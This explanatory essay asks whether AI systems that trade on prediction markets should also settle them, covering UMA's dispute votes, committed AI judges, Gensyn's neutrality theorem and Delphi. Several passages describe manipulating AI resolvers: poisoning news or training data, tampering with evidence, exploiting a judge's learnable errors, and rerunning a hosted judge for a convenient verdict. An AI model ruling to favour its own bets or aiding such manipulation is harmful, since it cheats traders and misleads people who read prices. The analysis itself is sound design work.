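# Should AI systems that trade on forecasts also resolve them?

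## How forecasts are traded and settled, and where AI does both jobs

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. They bet on elections, interest rates, football matches and the price of bitcoin, and outsiders use the prices as a running estimate of how likely each event is. Two of the largest markets are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Radde (2026) reports in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* that trading on the two doubled from May to July 2026, mostly because of sports.

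Once the event is over, a resolver decides what happened. The resolver can be a person, a committee, a token vote or a model, and its decision, called the resolution, determines who gets paid. The oracle is the whole procedure that delivers the resolution to the market, including any appeals. Until recently, resolvers were people or simple data feeds. Language models now do some of this work, and similar models forecast and trade on the same questions. This has led to a debate about whether to allow a dual role, in which the same model, model family or operator both bets on a question and settles it.

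### What a contract pays

In a market on whether a central bank will cut rates in March, a "yes" contract might trade at 60 cents. It pays $1 if the market resolves yes and nothing if it resolves no, so the buyer either gains 40 cents or loses 60. Someone else buys "no" for 40 cents, and the winner collects both stakes, which total $1.

A trader who puts the chance of a cut at 70% expects to make 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 cents per contract, before fees, by buying at 60 cents, so has a reason to buy. A trader who puts it at 50% has a reason to sell. Their orders move the price until neither side expects an easy profit. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that this is why practitioners often read the price as a probability.

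The contract pays according to the resolution, even if the resolution is wrong. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and traders think there is a 25% chance that, if it doesn't happen, the resolver will wrongly declare that it did. A contract that pays $1 if the event is declared to have happened is then worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 29 cents. Anyone who reads that price as the probability of the event overestimates it by a factor of almost six. Traders have no reason to correct the price, because it matches the contract's expected payout. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), a test bed for automated trading, lists settlement risk alongside fees among the factors that determine how well a trader does.

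### Forecasting and resolving are different jobs

A forecaster gives a probability for something unknown. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. A resolver decides from the evidence whether an event happened, using criteria written before trading began. Kota considers resolving closer to fact-checking than to forecasting.

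The hard part of resolving a contract can be interpreting its criteria. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket contract on a peace deal with Iran got stuck after the parties reached an interim agreement, because the contract required a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). Even with all the facts about the agreement, someone still had to decide what "permanent" covered. A trader who had forecast the diplomacy perfectly could still lose money by misjudging how the resolver would read that word, so in practice predicting the resolver's decision is part of the trader's job.

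An AI's dual role as trader and resolver matters most where the resolver has some discretion. Some markets leave almost none. Polymarket settles its short-term contracts on whether an asset will go up or down by comparing two average prices from a data feed run by the oracle company Chainlink, so the same observations always give the same result. Kalshi's own staff check outcomes against sources named in advance, and a review committee handles ambiguous cases.

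### How UMA settles a Polymarket question

Most of Polymarket's other questions go to UMA, a blockchain protocol whose token holders rule on disputes. UMA uses an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone pays to dispute it in time. The procedure described below is current as of late November 2026.

Each market opens with written rules that specify a source, an end date and how to treat edge cases. Polymarket may publish clarifications later, but they cannot change the question's basic intent. When the outcome seems clear, a proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. The proposer loses the bond if the answer is wrong or premature.

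Polymarket restricts who can propose outcomes in some markets, although it describes proposing as open to anyone. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* admits addresses with at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Polymarket decides market by market whether to apply a whitelist, and most proposals are subject to one, according to an unofficial handbook, Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*. Anyone can still dispute a proposal.

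Once an answer is proposed, anyone who thinks it is wrong has two hours to challenge it by posting a bond of the same size as the proposer's. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Nearly all proposals settle this way, and Kota puts the share that are disputed at about 1.5%.

A first dispute opens a new round of proposals. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026), which audited UMA's new contracts for Polymarket in July, explains that the token holders still vote on the disputed request, but their ruling settles only the abandoned round. The market follows the new round, and if the second proposal goes undisputed for two hours, it resolves the market.

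A second dispute puts the market's outcome to the token holders. A debate on the chat service Discord lasts 24 to 48 hours, followed by a vote of about 48 hours. In early December 2026, a contract on whether bitcoin would move out of wallets attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor, reached this stage after traders challenged two "yes" proposals in a row, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026).

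To vote, holders must stake (lock up) their UMA tokens, and each staked token counts. According to UMA's *FAQs*, voters submit their votes in encrypted form during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24, so that nobody can copy another's vote. An answer wins if at least 5 million tokens take part in the vote and 65% of all staked tokens back it. A vote that misses either threshold rolls over to the next round.

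A voter who backs a losing answer or does not vote loses 0.1% of their stake, or 10 tokens on a stake of 10,000. Winning voters share the tokens lost in proportion to their own stakes, by the formula in UMA's *DVM 2.0*. If voters with 80% of the stake back the winning answer and the rest vote against it or do not vote, each winner gains 0.025% of their stake.

"Losing" here means being outvoted. UMA has no separate record of the truth to check votes against, so a voter who is right when the majority is wrong loses the same 0.1%. The design relies on what game theorists call a Schelling point, an answer that people who cannot confer expect each other to choose. It assumes that the true answer is usually the most obvious one.

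These penalties are small beside a large position, and UMA does not claim that they are the main deterrent. It mainly argues that corruption should cost voters more than it earns them, because they cannot withdraw their stakes for a week, a corrupt ruling would wreck the token's price before they got out, and an attacker would need 65% of the tokens to force one. But a voter with few tokens and many contracts could gain more on the contracts than they lost on the tokens. According to figures relayed in Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a voter had an open position in the disputed market in more than 300 disputes over one year.

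Resolution does not depend on the vote alone. In the contracts that OpenZeppelin audited, an answer takes effect only when an approved account settles it, and a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also resolve a market directly. The auditors assumed that UMA's own operators would act in good faith.

### Where models already trade, forecast and resolve

The AI company Arcada Labs gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade with on Kalshi between January 12 and March 9, 2026. All six lost money there, between 16.0% and 30.8% (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Arena*). The same models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, where they traded for the last month of the trial. Since September 2026, retail customers of the investing app Public have been able to describe a strategy to an AI agent that trades on Kalshi for them. But the agent first turns the request into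 fixed rules, which the customer must approve before the code runs (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

The best available figure for how much of the trading is done by AI covers all machine-run wallets, whether or not they use AI. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) examined every Polymarket trade from September 2025 to mid-August 2026. It counted a wallet as machine-run if, in at least one month, the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. About 0.5% of wallets passed this test, and they placed 63% of the trades. In August, 49% of the money traded was in trades with a machine-run wallet on at least one side.

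That is a sound lower bound for automation, but it is little help in identifying language models. The test catches a ten-line script that runs nonstop but misses a model that thinks for twenty minutes before each order. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, by Silverman, Popper and Patino, identifies bots by how often they trade, which has the same drawback.

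AI models also resolve questions, or help to. UMA has an AI proposer, the Optimistic Truth Bot, which Kota says is about 90% accurate at half a cent per question. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The best model agreed with UMA's final resolution 89.58% of the time, though that resolution is not necessarily correct. UMA allows bots to propose, dispute and vote. Its published rules on automation do not restrict which contracts a bot's owner may hold, so a program that trades on Polymarket can already vote on its own bets.

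On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, participants submit probabilities instead of trading contracts, and the platform scores them once the question resolves. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no, and lower scores are better. A good forecaster can gain without a counterparty losing the same amount. Participants compete for rankings, reputation and sometimes prizes, and AI developers can also gain a benchmark result worth advertising.

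That removes the cash motive for a false resolution but leaves others. A model that resolves questions it has also forecast can improve its own record with a single ruling. Scores, like prices, also depend on the resolver's ruling rather than on the event itself. With the unreliable resolver from the earlier example, a forecaster who knows that the event has a 5% chance would still get the best expected Brier score by forecasting 29%.

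### Degrees of dual role

The table sets out four degrees to which the AI that trades and the AI that resolves can be "the same AI", each of which raises different objections. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and a model family is a group of models from one developer that share training data, methods or base weights.

| Who trades and who resolves | What they have in common | The question it raises |
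|---|---|---|
| The same running agent | Weights, memory and the position itself | Does knowing its own position change its finding? |
| Separate copies of one model | Weights, but no memory | Can the trading copy foresee the resolver's mistakes, and does the resolver favour answers like its own? |
| Different models of one family | Some training data, methods or base weights | How much of the shared error and favouritism remains? |
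| Different models under one operator | An owner who keeps the profits | Can the operator pick or steer the resolver to suit its position? |

In the Arcada trial, each trading agent received its current portfolio at the start of every trading cycle and kept notes from one cycle to the next. None of the models resolved markets, but if Arcada had asked one to rule on a market it was trading, its instructions would have included the size of its bet.

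A fresh copy of the same model would have no information about the bet, but it might still misread an ambiguous clause the same way the trading copy did. A trader could easily find this out by running the contract's rules through the model before buying, and could profit from it without any collusion.

Two of the six models were versions of xAI's Grok and so belong to one family. Being in the same family does not establish how far models share their mistakes, so that has to be measured. Arcada operated all six models, which came from five developers. If Arcada had also chosen the resolver, it would have had a conflict of interest even if it had picked a model unrelated to any of its traders.

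The table does not rank arrangements from dangerous to safe, because shared errors and shared financial interests are separate risks. Two copies of one model may make all the same errors even when they are run by strangers with no financial interest in common. Two unrelated models run by one trading firm serve the same financial interest, though they may share few errors.

There are three main answers to whether AI systems should hold both roles. The first is to fix the resolver in advance. Gensyn, a decentralised AI company, argues that if nobody can alter the resolver's weights or prompt after the market opens, traders' positions can do little to influence its answer, and it matters much less who trades with the same model. The second, used by UMA, lets resolvers trade and relies on bonds, rewards and penalties to make honesty more profitable than cheating. The third is to keep traders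 out of resolution and give people the final say. Kota proposes a partial version, in which questions that AI resolvers disagree on go to human arbitrators.

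## The case for an AI judge fixed in advance, whoever trades

In January 2026 Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed that prediction markets have a language model resolve their hardest contracts, and that nobody be able to alter the model once trading has begun. He opens a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* with a contract on Venezuela's presidential election, on which people traded more than $6 million. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders didn't know whether the resolver would follow official information, under which Maduro had won, or the consensus of credible reporting, under which the opposition had.

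Hall's remedy is to commit to an AI judge when the market is created. The market's creator names an exact model version, writes the exact prompt and lists the sources the model may consult. The blockchain stores a cryptographic commitment to these choices, which would expose any later change. Traders can inspect the setup before they bet, and stay away if they dislike it. After the event, the chosen model runs on that prompt and its answer settles the market.

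### Predictable rather than perfect

A model owns no contracts or UMA tokens, and nobody can bribe it. Hall grants that it will make mistakes, which might include misreading an article, inventing a fact or applying the criteria inconsistently. But traders who know which model will judge can allow for its tendencies, so he argues, "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." If a model tends to count provisional agreements as agreements, traders will pay more for "yes" on a peace deal.

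Hall does not discuss AI traders, but his argument extends easily to them. A trading agent built on the judge's own model is in the same position as any other trader that has studied the judge. The agent cannot edit the judge's prompt, and the judge has no record of the agent's bets. A ban on such agents would also be hard to enforce, because an order to buy doesn't show which model chose it.

A predictable resolver helps traders more than it helps people who read the price. In the earlier example of the 29-cent contract, traders had predicted the resolver perfectly, but the price still gave outsiders the wrong probability. Hall wants prices to be useful signals for society and lists reasonable accuracy among his requirements, so predictability alone doesn't meet his standard.

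Hall acknowledges other weaknesses. Someone allegedly edited an online map used to resolve a contract on territory in Ukraine, and a model told to read that map would have read the edited version. Attackers could also plant stories in small news outlets or, with much more effort and far in advance, in a model's training data. Hall would start with low-stakes contracts and let people decide which models to trust and how to handle obviously wrong answers. They would have to agree on those rules before a market opened, because a committee that could step in afterwards would have the discretion he is trying to remove.

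Hall works with the research lab of a16z, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. The firm's crypto arm also led two funding rounds for Gensyn, the company behind the most formal version of the argument: $43 million in 2023 and $16.7 million in October 2025, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Gensyn sells the kind of judge it argues for, and takes 0.5% of the trading volume on its own AI-settled market. The two leading advocates of committed judges therefore share a backer with a financial interest in the idea, though Gensyn's mathematics is short enough for anyone to check.

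### Gensyn's theorem

Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised* argues that a contract's wording and resolver must be fixed before the first trade. If the operator can change either after people have bought, the price partly reflects guesses about what the operator will do. Gensyn therefore considers it more important for a resolver to be binding than to be clever or even correct. It suggests a fixed sequence of resolvers, starting with a simple script for clear cases, then a language model for messy ones, then a panel of models with a set voting rule if the single model isn't reliable enough. The creator chooses them all in advance, and the last one always produces an outcome, even if the facts remain in dispute.

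In July 2026 Gensyn published a theorem about what fixing the judge in advance can achieve. The theorem relies on credible neutrality, which means the resolver's answer depends on the facts and the evidence, never on who holds which position. Formally, given the truth and the state of the world, the probability of each answer is the same whatever bets people have made. A resolver can be neutral without being accurate. Gensyn's comic example is a potato, which can't tell anyone whether it rained on Tuesday, but no bet on the weather will change its output.

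The theorem concerns an oracle with two layers. A resolver gives a first answer, and token holders can then overturn it if the share of votes against it reaches a threshold, *a*. The first answer is wrong with probability *e*. An attacker who wants the wrong outcome controls part of the vote, and everyone else votes for the truth.

The first answer is right with probability 1 − *e*, and the attacker then needs at least a share *a* of the vote to overturn it. If the first answer is wrong, which happens with probability *e*, the attacker only has to stop the others from correcting it. A correction also takes a share of *a*, so an attacker with more than 1 − *a* can block it. When the threshold is 95%, just over 5% of the vote is enough to block a correction.

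Gensyn treats an attack as easier the smaller the share it needs. The ease of overturning a right answer is 1 − *a*, and the ease of protecting a wrong one is *a*. Multiplying each by the probability that the attacker gets that opening, and taking the larger result, gives the oracle's vulnerability:

vulnerability = max{(1 − *e*)(1 − *a*), *e* · *a*}

If the resolver is not neutral, people with positions can influence the first answer, and the designer has to plan for any value of *e* from 0 to 1. Each term in the formula is linear in *e*, so the worst case is at one end of that range. The formula gives 1 − *a* at *e* = 0 and *a* at *e* = 1, and the worst case is the larger of the two. Raising the threshold protects wrong answers planted by an attacker as well as right ones. The best compromise is *a* = 1/2, which leaves a vulnerability of 1/2.

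With a neutral resolver, *e* stays put when people bet, and the designer can choose *a* to suit it. As *a* rises, the first term falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

(1 − *e*)(1 − *a*) = *e* · *a*

Multiplying out the left side gives 1 − *e* − *a* + *e* · *a*. The *e* · *a* cancels, leaving *a* = 1 − *e*. The vulnerability at that threshold is *e*(1 − *e*).

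| First answer | Best threshold for overturning it | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Open to influence from traders | 50% | 0.5 |
| Neutral, wrong 50% of the time | 50% | 0.25 |
| Neutral, wrong 17% of the time | 83% | 0.141 |
| Neutral, wrong 5% of the time | 95% | 0.0475 |

The best argument for ignoring who trades is that a judge fixed in advance has the same error rate whether the traders are pension funds, hobbyists or a thousand copies of the judge. A guarantee about that error rate therefore holds for all of them.

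### Where the guarantee is weaker than it looks

The row for a neutral resolver that is wrong half the time describes a coin flip. On Gensyn's measure, an oracle that starts from a coin flip is half as vulnerable as one that starts from an informed proposer with a bet on the outcome. This is possible only because voters can later correct a wrong first answer. The measure is an index of how easy attacks are, so 0.0475 does not mean a 4.75% chance that a market settles wrongly.

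If an attacker holds 25% of the vote and the judge errs 5% of the time, a rule that lets a simple majority overturn the judge allows the honest 75% to correct every mistake. If overturning takes 95%, the honest voters fall short, and every mistake that favors the attacker stands. The 95% rule is safer when the attacker holds 60% of the vote, because a simple majority would let the attacker dictate every outcome, while the 95% rule leaves only the judge's mistakes to exploit.

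Gensyn's design protects somewhat less against middling attackers but much more against dominant ones. That tradeoff could make sense for UMA, because a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from May 2026, cited by Gensyn, found that nine wallets controlled nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes. However, Gensyn models UMA's vote as a simple majority for or against a proposed answer, which leaves out UMA's 65% requirement.

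Much depends on the assumption that everyone except the attacker votes for the truth. At a 95% threshold, slightly more than 5% of voters can keep a wrong answer in place through carelessness or an honest misreading, even without an attacker. Honest voters could easily have split far more evenly than that on the contract about a "permanent" peace with Iran. A threshold this high makes the judge's first answer nearly final, so the main concern becomes *e* itself.

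The designer also has to know *e*. If Gensyn set the threshold at 95% for a judge that was wrong 17% of the time, the vulnerability would be 0.17 × 0.95, or about 0.16, instead of the hoped-for 0.0475. Gensyn proposes to audit judges on past questions and to pay people who find biases. It also suggests letting the threshold follow the model's stated confidence, so that overturning an answer given with 80% confidence would take 80% of the vote. This works only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right and nobody with a position can influence that confidence. A judge's average error rate on past questions may also understate its error rate on disputed ones. Even the best model that Wen and colleagues tested on disputed questions differed from UMA's resolution about 10% of the time.

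Neutrality in Gensyn's sense doesn't protect the evidence from tampering either. In April 2026 a market on the temperature in Paris settled on the reading of a single airport sensor that contradicted every other weather source in the city. One trader won more than $21,000, and the authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor. A committed judge instructed to use that sensor would have been neutral, because its answer would have depended on the evidence and not on the bets, but the same trader would still have won. Gensyn leaves this problem to later work.

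A further refinement of the theorem covers an attacker who picks a target in advance. That attacker benefits only from one particular wrong answer, so it matters how the judge's errors are spread. In a race with five candidates, a judge that is wrong 5% of the time and spreads its errors evenly names any given loser 1.25% of the time. The best threshold is then about 98.7% and the vulnerability about 0.012. But Gensyn concedes that language models don't spread their errors evenly. The models favour confident wording and do worse in some languages and subjects, and Gensyn warns that such learnable patterns make an oracle cheap to attack. A trader running the same model as the judge is well placed to learn them, and the guarantee covers that trader only if *e* already reflects the questions such a trader would pick.

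Finally, the theorem assumes there is a true answer. There is one for whether it rains on Tuesday, but the dispute over the Venezuelan contract was partly about what would count as true. In that case, a committed judge can offer only a procedure that everyone could read beforehand.

### Getting the same answer twice

About a week after Hall's proposal appeared, Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objected on practical grounds that a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, even with identical settings. The losing side in a $200 million market could rerun the committed judge and get the opposite verdict, and nothing in Hall's scheme would establish which run counted.

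The cause is mostly rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, do many such sums in parallel, and the order varies. *LLM-42*, a paper by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, traces part of the variation to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch affects the order of the sums. A tiny difference can then change one word of the output, and all the later words build on it, so a verdict worth millions could in principle depend on how busy the server was.

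Turning off batching removes that source of variation, but the server can then handle far fewer requests. This matters less to a market, which needs its verdict only once, than to a company running a chatbot. But turning off batching doesn't help much if the person checking the verdict has a different kind of chip.

Gensyn's *Introducing REE* describes software for that harder case. REE, short for Reproducible Execution Environment, fixes the order of the sums and rounds the results of key functions the same way on all supported hardware. Each run produces the model's answer and a receipt that links the answer to the model, prompt and settings. Anyone can repeat the run on their own machine and compare the results. REE supports more than 40 open models.

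*EigenAI* (Alves, Patankar and colleagues, 2026) instead requires everyone to use the same GPU architecture. The operator publishes an encrypted log of each request and response, and during a challenge window any observer can ask for a rerun inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor. According to Bankless, EigenAI's answers matched in all 10,000 test runs, and an operator whose answer doesn't match loses money it has staked.

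Both systems answer the objection as Bankless put it, for models they can run. But when a call is so close that rounding noise could change the verdict, a reproducible verdict is still somewhat arbitrary, even though everyone gets the same one. This is easier to accept if, as Gensyn holds, a resolver should above all be binding than if accuracy comes first.

Hosted models are a harder problem. Their developers keep the weights private, so outsiders can't run the models themselves, and developers also retire old versions. Someone who opened a market in 2026 on the 2028 US presidential election and named a hosted model as judge would be relying on its developer to keep that version available for two years. A commitment on a blockchain can't oblige the developer to do so. The market's creator could name a fallback model in advance, similar to Gensyn's ladder, but traders would then have to predict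 how each model would rule and which one would be used.

An open model avoids all this, since anyone can keep a copy of the weights, but it may be a weaker judge. Gensyn's *Create a Market*, part of the documentation for the test version of its platform, gives Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct as an example of a judge whose work others can verify. That model is fairly small and has no internet access in Gensyn's setup, so someone has to find the evidence for it.

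### Delphi, where AI agents trade and AI judges settle

Gensyn put these ideas into practice with Delphi, a market platform it launched on April 22, 2026. The creator of each market chooses a model to settle it. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* describes three tiers. The first is a hosted commercial model, which is quick and can search the web. The second is an open model run inside REE, which is slower but produces a receipt that others can check. In the third, an outside company runs REE on the creator's behalf.

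Delphi's contracts treat people and software agents alike, and Gensyn supplies tools that let agents find markets, track their positions and trade. The company expects machines to open, trade and settle more of the interesting markets over time. It calls this "a closed loop" and considers it a strength, because agents will trade in niche markets that too few people follow. The test documentation lists GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 among the hosted judges. Gensyn describes nothing that would stop an agent built on Claude from betting in a market that Claude will settle.

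Gensyn may end up supplying both forecasters and judges. The title of its page *machines that predict the future* is also the company's stated mission, and Gensyn's *News* describes a model in training, open-8b, that the company intends to use. If Gensyn did supply both, the committed weights would stop it from adjusting a judge after trading began, but it could still decide which judges to offer.

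Ben Fielding, Gensyn's chief executive, told The Block that a judge's weights are fixed once the market's creator has chosen it, and that anyone can rerun its reasoning. His description fits only the markets that use REE. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* says that nobody can guarantee an identical rerun of a hosted model, and that traders in markets that use one have to trust the creator and the cloud provider.

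Delphi departs further from the theory in the role it gives the market's creator. The creator puts up the initial money, keeps a position in the market as a result, and writes the prompt that will settle it. Hall's defence applies to the prompt, because traders can read it before they bet and stay out if they notice a slanted clause. But in the test version, according to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, a creator who chose a hosted judge also runs the prompt after trading closes, pastes in the response and selects the outcome it indicates. Since hosted models can vary from run to run, a dishonest creator could keep running the prompt until a convenient answer appeared.

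REE prevents that kind of shopping around only if the evidence stays the same, and the creator supplies the evidence. Gensyn's example is a market on whether oil will pass $120. The creator looks up the price, $107, and adds it to the prompt, and the model returns "no". If the creator had entered $127, the model would presumably have returned "yes", and the receipt would have confirmed that it had processed $127 correctly. Gensyn acknowledges that a receipt doesn't prove the data is correct, only that the computation is.

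This breaks credible neutrality because the person who chooses the model's evidence has a position and knows who has bet what, even though the model has no information about the bets. By Gensyn's own analysis, an oracle that traders can influence in this way can't guarantee a vulnerability below 1/2. Delphi's test version may do worse, because its instructions go straight from the creator choosing an outcome to the payouts, without the vote that the theorem relies on to correct mistakes.

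The live platform worked in much the same way when Gaspar described it for the crypto broker FalconX in *Innovations in Prediction Markets*. Creators settled their markets by hand and fetched the data for REE judges themselves. Gensyn may have automated some of this since. Its roadmap, as published in Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* (2026), scheduled an addition to Delphi called AutoSet for the third quarter of that year, with no description of what it would do.

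Creators have reasons to be honest. They earn 1.5% of the trading volume when a market settles, which comes to $1,500 on $100,000 of trades, and anyone can compare the data in a receipt with the public source. But a creator with a large enough position could still make more than the fee by settling dishonestly. Creators may also be able to profit without lying, by not settling at all. Gaspar reports that if a creator misses the 24-hour deadline, Delphi pays everyone the value of their contracts at the closing price. A creator whose contracts were about to become worthless could gain by letting the deadline pass, as long as that payment was more than the creator lost by not settling. In the test version, the creator's losses included the money put up to start the market, and traders got refunds instead of the closing price.

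These faults lie in the steps that Delphi did not fix in advance, so they don't count against committed judges in general. A market could fix the model, the prompt, and when and how evidence is collected. It could also have someone without a position run the judge, and publish the first result whatever it was. Who trades would then matter much less, although those who knew the judge best would still have an edge.

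## The case for letting resolvers trade and paying them to be honest

Hall and Gensyn want a resolver with nothing to gain from its answer. Many of UMA's voters do have something to gain, and one, who goes by Scout, has defended this publicly. He sat on a committee at UMA.rocks, a startup that votes on behalf of people who pool their tokens with it. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he routinely bet on disputes he was helping to settle. According to Chepkova's *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026), he said markets could have either "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". UMA.rocks had removed him over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied.

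Scout's reason was that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research, as ReadOn relates in *Strange Judges*. The *Journal* article, Osipovich and Kessler's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (2026), opens with a dispute that needed more research than that. A Canadian named Garrick Wilhelm had bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a deal with Hezbollah. Ruling well required reading the contract closely and learning something about Lebanon, and people with money in the market had a reason to do both.

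Knowing the truth helps traders decide what to bet on. But once they have bet, they profit if the market resolves the way they bet, whatever the truth is. Scout's argument is strongest if well-informed traders mostly bet on the correct outcome, because their votes would then match the truth. Even then, every "yes" contract has a matching "no" contract, so the bets alone don't make a truthful result more likely. The informed side would also need more tokens, or the other side would need a reason to vote against its own bets. Economists and computer scientists have tried to provide that reason through financial incentives.

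### Two traders who settle their own market

*Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) models trading when nobody pays resolvers to be honest. Alice and Bob each have some private evidence about a question. Alice trades first, and then Bob may trade. Afterwards both vote yes (1) or no (0), and each contract pays the average of the two votes. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes according to his evidence.

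They trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and pays traders for moving it closer to the final outcome. Under one common rule, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *r* when the outcome is *v* earns (*v* − *p*)² − (*v* − *r*)².

Suppose the price starts at 50 cents and Alice raises it to 75. She now earns more from a higher outcome, so she will vote yes, and Bob can tell this from the price. He has two options:

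- He can vote yes as well. The outcome is then 1, and he earns 0.25², or 0.0625, by moving the price from 75 cents to $1.
- He can vote no. The outcome is then 0.5, and he earns the same 0.0625 by moving the price back to 50 cents.

So 75 cents is the highest price at which Bob will vote with Alice. At 80 cents, he would earn 0.04 by voting with her and 0.09 by voting against her. Alice therefore stops at 75 cents, both vote yes, and she takes three quarters of the joint profit. Bob's own evidence doesn't affect his vote, and they don't need to communicate because he can work out how to vote from the price.

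Alice's price becomes an honest estimate of the outcome only when Bob is very likely to stay out of the market, since she then has to predict an honest vote. If Alice thinks there is a 25% chance that Bob's evidence points to "no", the chance that he stays out has to be more than about 95%.

Two voters with half the power each are an extreme case, and Chakraborty and Das expect the temptation to weaken as each voter's influence shrinks. But they had Augur in mind, an early decentralised prediction market that relied on the votes of "reporters" who could also bet on the markets they decided.

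### Paying resolvers to agree with a stranger

Augur paid reporters out of trading fees and added a reputation system for them. But Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) point out in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* that Augur's designers had no proof that the incentives were strong enough and didn't justify the numbers they chose. Their own design, which was meant to improve on Augur's, lets resolvers, whom they call arbiters, hold contracts because nobody can check whether an arbiter placed a given trade in an anonymous market. A ban would therefore mostly restrict arbiters who were honest enough to obey it.

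In their design, each arbiter examines the evidence after trading closes and reports yes or no without seeing anyone else's report. A "yes" contract then pays in proportion to the share of arbiters who reported yes. If seven out of ten do, it pays 70 cents.

Setting the payout by the share of arbiters who report yes limits the damage one arbiter can do. Under majority rule, a single report can decide whether every contract pays $1 or nothing. With ten arbiters and a proportional payout, one report moves the payout by 10 cents at most. This rule also changes what the price means, since traders now bet on the share of arbiters who will say yes. A badly worded question still gets a definite payout, such as 50 cents if the arbiters split evenly.

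The market also pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays them only if their reports match. This is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that check people's reports against one another when there is no record of the truth. A flat reward for matching would encourage arbiters to report the answer they expected from others, even when their own evidence supported a different one. The payment therefore has to be larger when they agree on the less expected answer.

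The size of the payment depends on a few quantities:

- *m* is the number of arbiters.
- *n* is the number of contracts an arbiter holds, with a minus sign if the arbiter has bet on "no". |*n*| is the size of the position regardless of direction.
- μ₁ is the probability that another arbiter's evidence says yes, as judged by an arbiter whose own evidence says yes.
- μ₀ is the same probability as judged by an arbiter whose own evidence says no.
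- δ is μ₁ − μ₀. It measures how much an arbiter's own evidence reveals about what the others will find.
- *c* is the midpoint between μ₁ and μ₀.
- *k* is a dollar amount that scales the payments. Two arbiters who both report no get *kc* each, and two who both report yes get *k*(1 − *c*).

δ is close to 1 for a question like who won a basketball final, because anyone who looks it up finds the same winner. It is lower for whether a candidate lied in a televised debate, because people can watch the same debate and disagree.

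### How large the payment has to be

If an arbiter holds *n* "yes" contracts but has evidence pointing to "no", falsely reporting "yes" raises each contract's payout by 1/*m* and so earns the arbiter *n*/*m* on the contracts.

The lie also makes a match less likely. If everyone else is honest, the peer reports no with probability 1 − μ₀, so an honest report earns (1 − μ₀)*kc* on average. A false report earns μ₀*k*(1 − *c*). The difference between the two is

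(1 − μ₀)*kc* − μ₀*k*(1 − *c*) = *k*(*c* − μ₀) = *k*δ/2

The last step holds because *c* lies halfway between μ₀ and μ₁. Honesty is at least as profitable as lying if *k*δ/2 is at least *n*/*m*. The same reasoning applies to an arbiter who has bet on "no", which gives the general condition:

*k* ≥ 2|*n*| / (*m*δ)

Suppose ten arbiters rule on which candidate leads in the polls, and one of them holds 1,000 "yes" contracts. Let μ₁ be 0.9 and μ₀ be 0.1, so δ is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The condition gives *k* = 2 × 1,000 / (10 × 0.8), or $250, so a match pays $125. If the arbiter's evidence points to "no", an honest report has a 90% chance of matching and earns $112.50 on average, while a lie has a 10% chance and earns $12.50. The lie costs $100 in matching payments and gains $100 on the contracts, so the arbiter breaks even. Any larger *k* makes honesty pay more.

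The table gives the payments needed if any arbiter might hold 1,000 contracts. The last column, *mk*, is an upper limit on what the market could owe all the arbiters together.

| Arbiters | δ | Gain on contracts from one lie | *k* needed | Limit on total payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | $100 | $250 | $2,500 |
| 10 | 0.3 | $100 | $667 | $6,667 |
| 100 | 0.8 | $10 | $25 | $2,500 |

Arbiters must be paid more to be honest on unclear questions. Honest arbiters often disagree on these, so an arbiter who lies is less likely to lose a match with another arbiter's answer. Adding arbiters doesn't reduce the total payment. With 100 arbiters instead of 10, each has a tenth of the influence and needs a tenth of the payment, but there are ten times as many to pay.

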